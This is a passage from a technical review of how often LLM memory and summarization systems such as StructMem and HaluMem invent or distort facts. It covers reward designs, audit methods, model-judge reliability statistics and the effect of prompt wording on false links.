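so the invented part leaves the reward unchanged. It also adds no information about the conversation:

I(S; C) = I(S₁; C)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the only later question is what pet Ana has, "Ana adopted a dog" and "Ana adopted a dog to cope" earn the same reward.

The argument is sound, but Jeong and colleagues overstate it in Lemma 1, which says that fabrication "severs the summary's dependence on the true history". That can't be right for the whole summary, because the model has only the history to predict the answers from. They acknowledge in their appendix that some information from the history is necessary. Moreover, because the rewards are equal, they neither encourage nor discourage invented text. Whether a model adds it depends on the model's earlier training, which Jeong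 and colleagues assume favours fluent, plausible continuations.

StructMem's model follows a prompt and has no such training. But its default of 15 retrieved entries is the setting that produced the most correct answers, and choosing settings this way has the same weakness, because a false link doesn't lower the score unless a question involves it. The Pride fest link even raised the score by a point.

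### A reward for using the input

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, *recursive consistency*, is a second reward for mutual information between the new summary and its immediate input, which consists of the previous summary and the latest exchange or piece of text. They estimate it with another model, the critic, which predicts each token of the summary twice, once with the input and once without:

reward = average over tokens of [log q(token | input) − log q(token | no input)]

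Here q is the critic's probability for a token, given the tokens before it. A token that is no more likely with the input than without it does not raise the score. The researchers rejected the reverse approach, reconstructing the input from the summary, because a summary can contain every true statement needed to do this and still include false ones. In a test on summaries of scientific papers, the critic ranked a good summary above one with altered facts 96% of the time, compared with 69% when it scored only the probability with the input.

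This reward can favour text that depends on the input but isn't supported by it. The phrase "to cope" is more likely after a message about leaving a job than after no message, so it could earn a positive reward. Circumstantial inferences generally have this problem because they start from something in the conversation. The previous summary is also part of the input, so repeating an error from it looks consistent.

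Jeong and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two tasks. In one, the model reads a scientific paper in pieces of 500 tokens and keeps a summary of at most 500 tokens. Another model then answers questions from that summary. In the other task, the model keeps a description of a simulated user's goals, mood and constraints during a chat with an assistant. GPT-4.1 then checked the claims in the final summaries against the source. In the table, "task" is a reward for results on the task itself, and "neither" is what remains after subtracting the supported and contradicted claims.

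| Rewards in training | Chats: supported | Chats: contradicted | Chats: neither | Papers: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 84.4% | 11.0% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Task | 87.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction | 89.8% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Task, prediction and consistency | 91.8% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The consistency reward reduced contradictions in the chats from 6.5% to 4.3%, a difference too large to be chance. But Lemma 1 is about additions unrelated to the history. Most of these should fall under "neither", and that share did not fall. Summaries with the reward also contained nearly twice as many supported claims (40.3 on average, compared with 22.0). That works out at roughly 1.9 contradicted claims per summary with the reward and 1.6 without it, so the contradiction rate fell but the number of contradictions did not. For the papers, contradictions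 were rare with or without the reward, and slightly more common with it.

Lemma 1 describes training with the prediction reward alone, which none of the runs did. Adding that reward to the task reward went along with slightly fewer contradictions, which is hard to reconcile with a severe failure. The consistency reward made the summaries of papers much more useful, and the score for answering questions from them rose from 51.5% to 66.4%. Contradictions did not become rarer, so less fabrication can't explain the improvement.

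The chats better support the broader worry about rewarding only results. The task reward depended on how accurately the model described the user at the end of the conversation. On that measure, the model trained with the task reward alone scored 8.79 out of 10, close to the 9.00 of the model trained with all three rewards. An assistant then used the descriptions while talking to simulated users, and GPT-4.1 rated the users' satisfaction. The average rating was 8.28 with descriptions from the task-only model, 8.58 with no description and 8.63 with descriptions from the model trained with all three rewards. Jeong and colleagues attribute the harm to errors and omissions in the middle of conversations, which misled the assistant but did not affect a reward based on the final description.

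## How can a summary be checked against the conversation?

To check a summary, a researcher has to decide what text to compare it with, how to divide it into items and how much inference to allow. Xu and colleagues checked StructMem's output in two ways, one for individual memory entries and one for links between events, and the HaluMem benchmark uses a third. Xu and colleagues found about 2% of StructMem's entries unsupported, whereas no system tested on HaluMem's medium set scored above 62% for accuracy, but these figures measure different things. Both also depend on model judges, whose reliability varies widely.

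### Checking entries against messages

In StructMem's first audit, a model judge receives a message and the entries that StructMem extracted from it. If the speaker shared a picture, its text description counts as part of the message. The judge lists every entry containing information that isn't in the message and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer from it, including fabrications, contradictions and speculative details.

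Xu and colleagues ran the audit on all ten LoCoMo conversations with three judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 2.84% of the entries, gpt-4o-mini 2.63% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 1.61%, for a mean of 2.36%. Conversation averages ranged from 1.12% to 3.59%.

Although the judges' totals were similar, in one conversation gpt-4o-mini flagged 4.83% of the entries and Qwen 0.60%. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the judges flagged the same entries, so the share of all entries with at least one flag could be anywhere from 2.84% (if the judges' choices overlapped as much as possible) to 7.08% (if they never overlapped). They do report high agreement between the three judges (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), but that figure is for marking answers to LoCoMo questions. They report no human check of either audit, and one of the judges, gpt-4o-mini, also wrote the entries.

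Checking an entry against a single message can make a faithful entry look unsupported. Suppose Tim writes "I'll be there until June" after discussing Galway in an earlier message. The entry "Tim will be in Galway until June" is faithful to the conversation, but a judge who sees only the later message can't confirm it. The entailment check in *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) has the same limitation, because it compares each entry with only the turn that matches it best.

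*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) uses a broader standard, checking whether a memory is supported by anything in the history available when the system wrote it. The paper tests this on 391 labelled memories. With more history, some models wrongly rejected fewer of the valid memories that depended on earlier evidence, but the models remained inconsistent at rejecting unsupported ones.

### Checking links between events

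StructMem's second audit checks the links that consolidation added. For each consolidation, StructMem writes two summaries. Summary A uses only the current entries in the buffer, and Summary B also uses the older entries that the similarity search retrieved. The judge receives both summaries, the current entries and a numbered list of the older ones. For each reference to an older event that appears in B but not in A, the judge identifies the older entry involved and marks the link as valid or spurious. A spurious link gets one of four labels: invented event, spurious connection, distorted event or wrong person.

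In the invented conversation between Ana and Ben, for example, the buffer on 20 June contains "Ana adopted a dog" and "Ben might move to Lisbon". Suppose the search retrieves two older entries, "Ana may leave the bakery" (3 May) and "Ben bought a bicycle" (10 May). Summary A reports only the dog and Ben's possible move. The table lists phrases that might appear in Summary B and the verdicts the instructions seem to require.

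| Phrase found only in Summary B | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana, who was thinking of leaving the bakery in May, adopted a dog" | Valid | The event is accurate and concerns the same person |
| "Ana, who left the bakery in May" | Distorted event | Ana only said she might leave |
| "Ben, who was thinking of leaving the bakery" | Wrong person | Ana said this about herself |
| "Ana, whose old dog died last year" | Invented event | No older entry mentions another dog |
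| "Ben, who bought a bicycle in May, might move to Lisbon" | Unclear | The bicycle has nothing to do with the move, but both concern Ben |
| "Ana adopted a dog to cope with her doubts about the bakery" | Unclear | The doubts are real, but the motive is invented |
| "Ana and Ben plan to move to Lisbon" | Not counted | The phrase refers to no older event |

The first six phrases count as links. Three are clearly spurious, so the hallucination rate is 50%. If the judge also rejects the two unclear ones, the rate is 83%.

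Judges can also find different numbers of links. In the summaries that StructMem wrote with its default prompt, gpt-4o-mini found 982 links, Qwen found 968 and DeepSeek found only 358. Some of this difference may come from how they count, since one sentence can refer to several older events. Because the counts differ, the judges' error rates have different denominators, and a judge that finds only the most obvious links may be assessing an easier or harder selection than the others.

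### Errors the link audit can miss

The link audit checks links against the stored entries and never shows the judge the original messages. If extraction had already changed Ana's "may leave" to "Ana left the bakery", the judge would accept a link based on that error.

The first audit gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. If 2.36% of entries are unsupported, errors are independent, and each link joins two entries, the share of links involving at least one bad entry is

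1 − (1 − 0.0236)² ≈ 4.7%

The 4.7% figure is higher than the share of links that any judge called spurious under the default prompt (0.61% to 3.63%). It is only an illustration, because a bad entry does not always ruin the link and many links involve more than two entries. But extraction errors could easily be as common as the errors the link audit was designed to find.

Requiring only a shared topic or person is also a lenient test for a valid link. LoCoMo's conversations have two speakers who mostly talk about their own lives, so nearly every older entry shares a person with something in the buffer. The judge is supposed to reject links with "no meaningful relationship" to current events, but under the same-person rule it could accept almost any link, including the one about Ben's bicycle.

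Finally, the instructions call for a conservative judge that marks a link as spurious only when it is clearly problematic. *MEMOIR* (2026), which describes another memory system for agents, includes a prompt with nearly the opposite emphasis. It tells the judge to "FIND A FABRICATION" and to search hard for any name, number, date or relation that the stored entries don't support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. The paper also includes a more neutral version of the prompt, which accepts anything the entries state or directly imply.

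A judge instructed to be conservative will probably miss some false links, and one instructed to expect fabrications will probably reject some true links. Running both on the same summaries would show how much the measured rate of false links depends on the wording of the instruction. Xu and colleagues used only the conservative instruction.

### Did Caroline and Melanie go to Pride fest together?

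StructMem's claim that Caroline and Melanie enjoyed Pride fest together is hard to classify under any of these rules. It is based mainly on two entries, one in which Caroline had a great time there the year before and one in which Melanie enjoyed it "with the whole gang". A rival system with graph memory also dated a shared outing to June 2023.

Some evidence supports the shared outing. The two women talked about the same festival on the same day, and the gang could well have included Caroline. The LoCoMo question is about when they went "together", so its writer thought they had. But Caroline isn't named as part of the gang in any entry, and Melanie's entry has no year. In another entry, Melanie shows interest in Caroline's experience at a pride parade, which suggests that Caroline went to at least one such event without her.

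One way to test an inference is to suppose it is false and check whether the source could still be true. If Caroline and Melanie had gone to Pride fest separately, all the printed entries could still be accurate. The entries therefore make the shared outing plausible but do not entail it. By contrast, the sample entry "Tim will stay in Galway" follows directly from Tim's answer.

The link is unsupported under a strict standard, but a judge might accept it under the rule in StructMem's entry audit, which allows anything a reader could reasonably infer. Ferracane and colleagues would probably call it a circumstantial inference. *MemGuard* (2026) similarly separates fabricated stored memories, such as "User is a senior PM at Google" when the user never said so, from inferences that go well beyond what the user said, such as "User has anxiety disorder". The Pride fest link belongs with the inferences,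 although it has better evidence than that diagnosis.

LoCoMo's reference answer of 2022 agrees with StructMem, but *LazyMem*'s annotators found unsupported claims about time in the answer key. The original message would be better evidence. If Caroline wrote "we had a blast", the link is probably right and StructMem's extraction lost the "we". If she wrote "I had a blast", the link is a guess. A judge in the link audit cannot tell which she wrote, because it is given only the entry.

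### HaluMem

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, compare a system's stored memories with a list of memories that it should have stored. This makes it possible to measure omissions as well as false memories. The conversations are between an invented user and an AI assistant, and the researchers generated them in six stages:

1. They created a profile for each user, with stable traits, current circumstances such as job and health, and personal tastes.
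2. They planned how the user's life would change, mostly around career events.
3. They turned the plan into a dated sequence of events.
4. They wrote a summary of each session and listed its reference memories.
5. They generated the dialogues, planted false statements in them and checked the reference memories against the result.
6. They wrote questions with answers that can be traced to particular memories.

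In each planted statement, or *distractor*, the assistant mentions something false that resembles a real memory, and the user doesn't confirm it. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant says the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, while the user speaks of Linda and Joseph. A system that stores Mark's name has treated the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user.

The medium set has 20 users, about 160,000 tokens of dialogue per user, 14,948 reference memories and 3,467 questions. The long set keeps the same memories and questions but adds unrelated material, such as maths problems and general knowledge questions, until each user has about a million tokens.

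Eight annotators checked 700 sessions from the medium set, just over half the total. They judged 95.70% of the items correct, meaning the dialogue supported the reference memory or the question and its answer. This is good evidence that most listed memories are real. It doesn't show that the lists are complete, and it didn't test GPT-4o, the model that scored the memory systems.

The three main measures for extraction are:

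recall = reference memories correctly stored / all reference memories

accuracy = sum of the scores of stored memories / number of stored memories

false memory resistance = distractors ignored / all distractors

To measure accuracy, GPT-4o compares each stored memory with the dialogue and the reference memories. It gives 2 points if the whole memory is supported, 1 if only part of it is, and 0 if none of it is. The formula presumably converts these points to 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose a system stores "Ana may leave the bakery", which is supported, and "Ana adopted a dog to cope". Ana did adopt a dog, but the system invented the motive, so the memories would score 1 and 0.5. Accuracy would be 75%, although half of the memories contain an unsupported claim.

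The researchers also report *target precision*, which is accuracy calculated only for memories about subjects on the reference list. These are the results on the medium set:

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Target precision | False memory resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.91% | 60.86% | 86.26% | 56.80% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.28% | 61.86% | 87.20% | 55.70% |
| Memobase | 14.55% | 32.29% | 92.24% | 80.78% |
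| MemOS | 74.07% | 59.55% | 86.25% | 44.94% |
| Supermemory | 41.53% | 60.83% | 90.32% | 51.77% |

A sixth system, Zep, is missing because its interface doesn't return all the memories from a session, so the researchers couldn't check its extraction.

False memory resistance is misleading on its own, because a system that stores nothing ignores every distractor. Memobase had the highest resistance and by far the lowest recall. On the long set, Mem0's resistance rose from 56.80% to 87.65%, but its recall fell to 3.23%, so it had mostly stopped storing memories. MemOS had high recall and low resistance.

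The same problem affects HaluMem's test of updating, in which a system has to replace an old memory when the user's situation changes. All the systems made false updates in fewer than 2% of cases, but on the medium set they missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made. Chen and colleagues caution that the low rate of false updates doesn't necessarily show that the systems are good at avoiding hallucination. When the systems' memories were used to answer questions, 35% to 67% of the answers on the medium set were correct and 15% to 30% were hallucinated.

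Accuracy is much lower than target precision for every system because memories about subjects outside the reference list score much lower than the rest. Mem0 stored 16,291 memories, of which 10,556 were about subjects on the list and scored 86.26%. For overall accuracy to be 60.86%, the other 5,735 must have scored about 14% on average, assuming both percentages were calculated by pooling all the memories. The same calculation gives 4% for Memobase and between 11% and 15% for the other three systems.

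That is surprisingly low, because GPT-4o is also given the dialogue and should give full marks to a true detail that the reference list omits. The systems may have invented most of these memories or misinterpreted the assistant's remarks. GPT-4o may also have gone against its instructions and marked down true memories because they weren't on the list. The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations, and a human check of a few hundred such memories would help. Until then, target precision is the safer figure, although it leaves out any memory on a subject that the list doesn't cover.

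### Why the two results differ so much

An accuracy of about 62% might suggest a hallucination rate of 38%, some 16 times StructMem's 2.36%. That comparison is wrong for several reasons.

| | StructMem's entry audit | HaluMem's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The original message | The dialogue and the reference memories |
| Inference allowed | Anything a reader could reasonably infer | Only what the source states or entails |
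| Partly supported memory | Counts as hallucinated | Receives half marks |
| Judge | Three models | GPT-4o |
| Conversations | Two people talking | A user and an assistant, with planted errors |
| Systems tested | StructMem | Mem0, MemOS and others |

HaluMem gives half marks for partly wrong memories, which alone makes it impossible to convert one figure into the other. An accuracy of 62% could mean that 38% of the memories were completely wrong, or that 76% were partly wrong. StructMem's audit would flag a partly wrong entry the same way as an invented one, so this difference makes the gap larger, while the others probably make it smaller. For example, the entry about Tim's fantasy novel would probably lose marks on HaluMem, where the judge isn't allowed to use outside knowledge.

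Target precision is closer to what StructMem's audit measures, and its gap is smaller, with losses of 8% to 14%. But these figures can't establish whether StructMem extracts facts more faithfully than Mem0 or MemOS, because Chen and colleagues did not test StructMem. A fair comparison would apply both sets of instructions to the same entries.

### Checking summaries of an agent's work

Summaries of an agent's work can contain false claims about which files it changed or whether the tests passed. A reader can often check these claims against the agent's history, which contains the commands and their results. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, had Claude Opus 5 judge summaries written by coding agents. The judge received the work before and after each summary, scored the summary from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and had to cite evidence for every score. Four criteria measure how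 faithfully the summary reports the task's requirements, the current state of the code, past failures and the next steps. The fifth measures how useful the summary was to the agent afterwards.

The researchers used 79 coding tasks and repeated each evaluation three times. Summaries by a model trained to write them averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for a model without that training. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement could be very small.

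One of the weaker summaries reported an old database failure as the current test result, although a later test had succeeded. The agent kept trying to fix a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. The summary may have described the failure accurately, but it was wrong to present it as current. A judge that checked only the message reporting the failure would have accepted the claim.

This kind of score doesn't give a hallucination rate, because a summary can lose points for leaving out a failed attempt as well as for inventing a successful one, and the average doesn't separate the two. Repeating the evaluation reduces random variation in the judge's scores but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

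### How often do model judges agree with people?

Agreement with human annotators is a poor measure of a judge when errors are rare. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which involved a different task, judges and human annotators assessed whether 130 short texts read out from a coding model were faithful. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 122 texts (93.8%), but a judge that accepted everything would have matched that figure, because the annotators accepted 122 texts. GPT-5 caught one of the eight texts that the annotators did not accept. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught six, although its overall agreement was only slightly higher at 96.2%.

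Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

GPT-5 accepted 128 of the texts, so 92.5% agreement was expected by chance alone. Its kappa was 0.18, compared with 0.69 for Claude. These numbers are imprecise because there were only eight negative cases, but they show that a high percentage of agreement can reflect little more than chance.

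The same problem applies to StructMem's 2.36%. If p is the true share of unsupported entries, t is the share of them that a judge catches, and f is the share of good entries that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

A measured rate of 2.36% means that f can't be much above 2.4%, so false alarms were rare, but it barely constrains t. If there were no false alarms, the true rate would be about 3% with a judge that catches six errors in eight, and about 19% with one that catches one in eight. If most of the flags were false alarms, the true rate could be below 2.36%. These catch rates are only examples, because they come from another task and other models, but Xu and colleagues don't report any for their own judges.

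A better test of a judge includes plenty of unsupported claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used samples in which one of the judges had labelled roughly half the claims as supported and half as unsupported. On one sample of 101 claims, three recent models agreed with a human annotator between 90.1% and 95.0% of the time. Two people who labelled the same 49 claims agreed on 87.8%. Recent judges seem to agree with a person about as often as two people agree with each other when the claims are clear and the source is available.

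Other results are much worse. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two models checked the same 1,000 summaries for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 found none, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5% of the summaries. Five annotators then reviewed 100 cases in which the models disagreed, without knowing which model had given which verdict. They sided with Claude in 84% and with GPT-5.2 in 38%, so they must sometimes have accepted both verdicts.

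In the study of search results, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. The same model can therefore be too lenient with one prompt and stricter than people with another, so a judge that does well in one study needs testing again for a new task. This includes StructMem's link audit, which is more unusual than the task in either study.

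The evidence from conversations is limited. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge and ordinary annotators against an expert's verdicts on 522 customer-support cases. The criteria included whether the notes were true to the conversation. The judge did better than the annotators on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster. Support calls mostly concern a specific problem and what the agent promised to do, so they probably leave less room for interpretation than a chat between friends.

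Ferracane and colleagues tested automatic checks on summaries of everyday chats, and the checks performed poorly. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a check accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. On summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, two entailment checks scored 47% and 50%. Asking ChatGPT a simple question scored 60%. The best method used a separate prompt for each type of error, then checked the suspicious passages again, and scored 70%.

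All these methods are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the prompted judges did better on summaries by older systems (72% to 76%) than on summaries by newer ones. Circumstantial inferences, which were common in the newer summaries, may explain part of the difference, since a claim that fits the conversation is harder to reject than an obvious mistake. The separate prompts helped especially with these inferences.

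A model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), taking the majority verdict of three runs raised the balanced accuracy of the open model Llama 3.1 from 59.1% to 61.4%, which was still not much better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did better.

### Errors in the human labels

Human judgments are not always a reliable standard either. If one sentence in a summary is unsupported, the whole summary should count as unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators tend to accept a summary when most of it is right. They had five open models judge each sentence separately in four collections of labelled summaries. They then compared scoring each summary by its lowest sentence score, which follows the strict rule, with scoring it by the average.

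On two of the collections, the average matched the human labels better for all five judges. On the other two, it did so for three of the five. An annotator also reviewed summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These summaries made up 2% to 40% of those labelled faithful, depending on the collection. The annotator found that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by every judge were unfaithful.

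Benchmarks for fact-checking models also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used model judges to find suspicious examples, reviewed them by hand, and identified 117 with wrong labels and 159 that were ambiguous. A judge that correctly rejects a false claim can therefore be scored as wrong because the human label is wrong.

Checking one sentence at a time makes small errors easier to notice, but the judges still aren't accurate enough to measure very low error rates. Zhang and colleagues compared their judges' labels with one person's labels for 492 sentences. Labels from the best judge, Qwen3-32B, differed from the person's on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection, and labels from the worst differed on up to 29%. With that much disagreement, a judge can flag suspicious passages for a person to review, but it can't reliably tell a memory system with 2% unsupported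 entries from one with 4%.

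## How much do instructions to cite dates and concrete connections change the rate?

Xu and colleagues found far fewer false links when StructMem's consolidation prompt told the model to cite times and focus on concrete connections. Their three judges marked between 0.6% and 3.6% of the links to older events as false with these two requirements, and between 7% and 20% without them. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends heavily on the judge, and the experiment can't show which requirement was responsible.

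### The two prompts

Xu and colleagues ran both versions of the prompt on all ten LoCoMo conversations. They call StructMem's default prompt *constrained*. To make the *unconstrained* version, they removed the "explicit requirements for timestamp citations and concrete dependency focus". Two lines of the default prompt fit this description, and both are about how a summary should bring in older events:

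- "Cite specific times if available", followed by a sample date
- "Focus on concrete connections, not general patterns"

Elsewhere, the default prompt also lists dates and times among the details to preserve and tells the model to integrate related events "naturally with timestamps". The description doesn't cover these lines, so the unconstrained prompt probably still asked for dates, but with less emphasis. If so, the experiment compares stronger and weaker emphasis on dates, and a prompt that never mentioned them might do worse.

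gpt-4o-mini wrote the summaries for both prompts. The judges compared each one with a summary that used no older events, then classified every added link as valid or spurious. The paper doesn't mention whether summaries from the unconstrained prompt were compared with ones also written from that prompt. If they weren't, a judge could have mistaken some differences in style for added links.

### Results

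| Judge | False links, default prompt | False links, unconstrained prompt | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 6 of 982 (0.61%) | 72 of 966 (7.45%) | 6.8 points | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 of 968 (3.41%) | 213 of 1,065 (20.00%) | 16.6 points | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 358 (3.63%) | 104 of 687 (15.14%) | 11.5 points | 4 |

gpt-4o-mini has the largest ratio but the smallest difference, because it found so few false links with either prompt. The differences are easier to interpret. For every 100 links, the default prompt produced 7 to 17 fewer false ones. Even without the requirements, the judges accepted 80% to 93% of the links.

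The next table gives the rate of false links in each conversation, first with the default prompt and then with the unconstrained one.

| Conversation | gpt-4o-mini | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv-26 | 0.0% → 5.6% | 4.3% → 22.8% | 8.3% → 17.2% |
| conv-30 | 0.0% → 4.8% | 0.0% → 7.6% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| conv-41 | 3.7% → 12.5% | 0.8% → 17.4% | 3.2% → 8.1% |
| conv-42 | 0.0% → 8.0% | 5.4% → 18.9% | 2.1% → 9.2% |
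| conv-43 | 0.0% → 3.7% | 3.8% → 9.6% | 15.0% → 12.2% |
| conv-44 | 0.0% → 5.8% | 9.9% → 22.2% | 5.1% → 18.2% |
| conv-47 | 0.9% → 10.7% | 4.4% → 29.6% | 0.0% → 23.2% |
| conv-48 | 1.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 25.2% | 0.0% → 17.7% |
| conv-49 | 0.0% → 8.6% | 2.2% → 16.3% | 0.0% → 16.4% |
| conv-50 | 0.0% → 9.2% | 1.8% → 26.3% | 2.2% → 19.6% |

The default prompt produced fewer false links in all 30 combinations of judge and conversation, and a lower rate of false links in 29 of them. The exception was conv-43, where DeepSeek found 6 false links out of 40 with the default prompt and 9 out of 74 with the other prompt, so the default prompt's rate was higher.

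All three judges assessed the same ten conversations, so these are not 30 separate tests. It is safer to consider each judge separately and count each conversation once. If the prompt made no difference, the rate would be equally likely to rise or fall in each conversation. There would then be a 0.2% probability of a result at least as one-sided as the ten out of ten from both gpt-4o-mini and Qwen, and a 2% probability for DeepSeek's nine out of ten. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the direction of the effect.

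### How precise are the ratios?

The ratios are much less certain than the direction. If a judge finds a false links among n with one prompt and b among m with the other, a rough 95% range for the ratio of the two rates comes from

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

This gives 5 to 28 for gpt-4o-mini, 4 to 8 for Qwen and 2 to 7 for DeepSeek. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the formula treats links as independent, but one misleading entry can cause several false links in the same summary.

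Single conversations also affect the ratios a lot. Four of the six false links that gpt-4o-mini found with the default prompt are in conv-41, and without that conversation gpt-4o-mini's ratio would be about 30 instead of 12. Leaving out conv-43 would raise DeepSeek's ratio from 4 to 7.

Someone who relies on these summaries may care more about how many of them contain a false link. LoCoMo conversations average about 27 sessions. If StructMem writes one summary per session, each summary contains about four links by Qwen's count. If errors are also independent, 58% of summaries would contain at least one false link without the requirements, and 12% with them. The same calculation gives 24% and 2% for gpt-4o-mini, and 34% and 5% for DeepSeek. These are only estimates because Xu and colleagues don't report the number of summaries.

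The ratios would shrink if judges checked links against the original conversation instead of the stored entries. The model that writes the summary is given only the entries, so no instruction about dates can correct a wrong entry. Based on the error rate for single entries, such mistakes might affect roughly 4.7% of links. Adding 4.7 points to every rate would reduce all three ratios to between 2 and 3 but leave the differences in percentage points unchanged.

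### Did the requirements also remove true links?

A model can avoid false links by writing fewer links of any kind, and the judges disagree on whether this happened. With the requirements in place, the number of valid links (total links minus false ones) rose from 894 to 976 according to gpt-4o-mini and from 852 to 935 according to Qwen, but fell 41%, from 583 to 345, according to DeepSeek.

By DeepSeek's count, the default prompt produced 48% fewer links than the unconstrained one, and false links fell from 104 to 13. If links had been dropped at random, the rate would have stayed the same and 54 false links would have remained. So about 50 of the 91-link drop can be attributed to the smaller number of links and about 41 to the lower rate. But the model may also have skipped the connections that were hardest to make, which would lower the rate without making any single link more accurate.

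The judges presumably read the same summaries, so DeepSeek's finding of half as many links with the default prompt and gpt-4o-mini's finding of slightly more can't both be right. DeepSeek's count was lower with the default prompt in all ten conversations, so one or two unusual conversations don't explain the disagreement. Perhaps the default prompt led the summarizing model to mention older events more briefly, and DeepSeek didn't count the brief mentions. A person could settle this by counting the links in a few dozen summaries.

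The audit doesn't penalize missing links, so a model that wrote one correct link and nothing else would get a perfect score. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which tested a method for training models to consolidate memories, found that omissions are common. They were the most common error even for the paper's own system, which left something out in 8.08% of memory updates, distorted a fact in 0.14% and added an unsupported one in 0.01%. The judge in those tests was gpt-4o-mini, which found the fewest false links in StructMem's summaries, so the two lower figures may be too low.

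### Which requirement made the difference?

Xu and colleagues write that the unconstrained prompt evaluates "explicit temporal anchors". But they also removed the line about concrete connections, which doesn't mention dates. The whole effect could come from either line, or the two could work only in combination. Testing two more prompts, each with one of the lines, would distinguish these possibilities.

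The instruction to draw concrete connections and avoid general patterns also resembles one of the judges' rules, which was to reject links based on "only superficial keyword overlap". The default prompt thus warned the model about one of the faults the judges were looking for. That is a sensible way to write a prompt, but it means a lower rate partly shows that the model followed the marking scheme.

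A judge could mark the link between Ben's bicycle and Lisbon as spurious even though it is accurate and merely pointless. It would then count the same as an invented event, which is much worse. The judges gave each false link one of four labels that would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only the totals, so it is unclear whether the default prompt prevented mostly inventions or mostly irrelevant asides.

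The experiment also provides little evidence about invented causes, since both prompts apparently asked for causes and the judges could accept made-up ones. For example, the sentence "On 20 June Ana, who had said on 3 May that she might leave the bakery, adopted a dog to cope" has two correct dates and a concrete connection, but the motive is made up.

### How far can the judges be trusted?

gpt-4o-mini both wrote the summaries and judged them, and it gave the lowest rates. Models often favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured the answers from its own model. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than their fellow judges ranked the same answers. The bias can also run the other way. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025)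 reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably.

There is no clear evidence that gpt-4o-mini judged its own writing leniently in general. It also wrote the memory entries, and when Xu and colleagues had the three models check those, it flagged more than Qwen did. More importantly, it wrote the summaries for both prompts, so constant leniency would lower both rates. If it missed two of every three false links with either prompt and never rejected a good one, the true rates would be about 1.8% and 22%, and the ratio would still be 12.

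The comparison is even less reliable if a judge's leniency depends on the prompt. A judge might be less suspicious of a link that includes a date, although a date doesn't prove that a claim is supported. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned casual, hedged remarks into confident, dated facts. In one case Mem0 turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". StructMem's judges could look for the linked event in the stored entries, but if an entry had already lost its hedge, a dated link to it would look sound. The judges' instructions also allowed "minor timestamp approximations", so the judges may have accepted some links with slightly wrong dates.

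Xu and colleagues report high agreement between the judges on answers to LoCoMo questions, but the judges must have disagreed about many links. With the unconstrained prompt, Qwen marked 213 links as false and gpt-4o-mini marked 72. Even if Qwen also marked all 72 of those, gpt-4o-mini must have accepted the other 141 or not counted them as links.

Qwen and DeepSeek agree more with each other than with gpt-4o-mini. When the ten conversations are ranked by their rate of false links with the unconstrained prompt, the correlation between Qwen's and DeepSeek's rankings is 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation with gpt-4o-mini is 0.44 for Qwen and 0.28 for DeepSeek. Ten conversations is a small sample, but the two judges that did not help write the summaries seem to have flagged the same problems, so their ratios of 6 and 4 are a better guide than gpt-4o-mini's 12.

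### Missing measurements

Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, no human labels for the links and no question-answering scores for the unconstrained prompt.

The lack of repeated runs is the least serious of these gaps. A model can write a different summary each time it gets the same prompt, but the results already cover ten conversations with many summaries each, and nearly all of them show an effect in the same direction. Repeating the experiment would mainly give a more precise estimate of the effect's size. It would also take little compute, since StructMem needed only 1,056 model calls and about 1.9 million tokens to build its memories for all of LoCoMo, and a repeat could reuse the stored entries.

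Human labels would add more. If the true rates were close to DeepSeek's, a person who checked 200 links from each prompt would expect to find about 30 false ones without the requirements and 7 with them. That gap is large enough to confirm the effect with modest work, provided the person didn't know which prompt had produced each link. Removing the dates first would help, because they could reveal the prompt.

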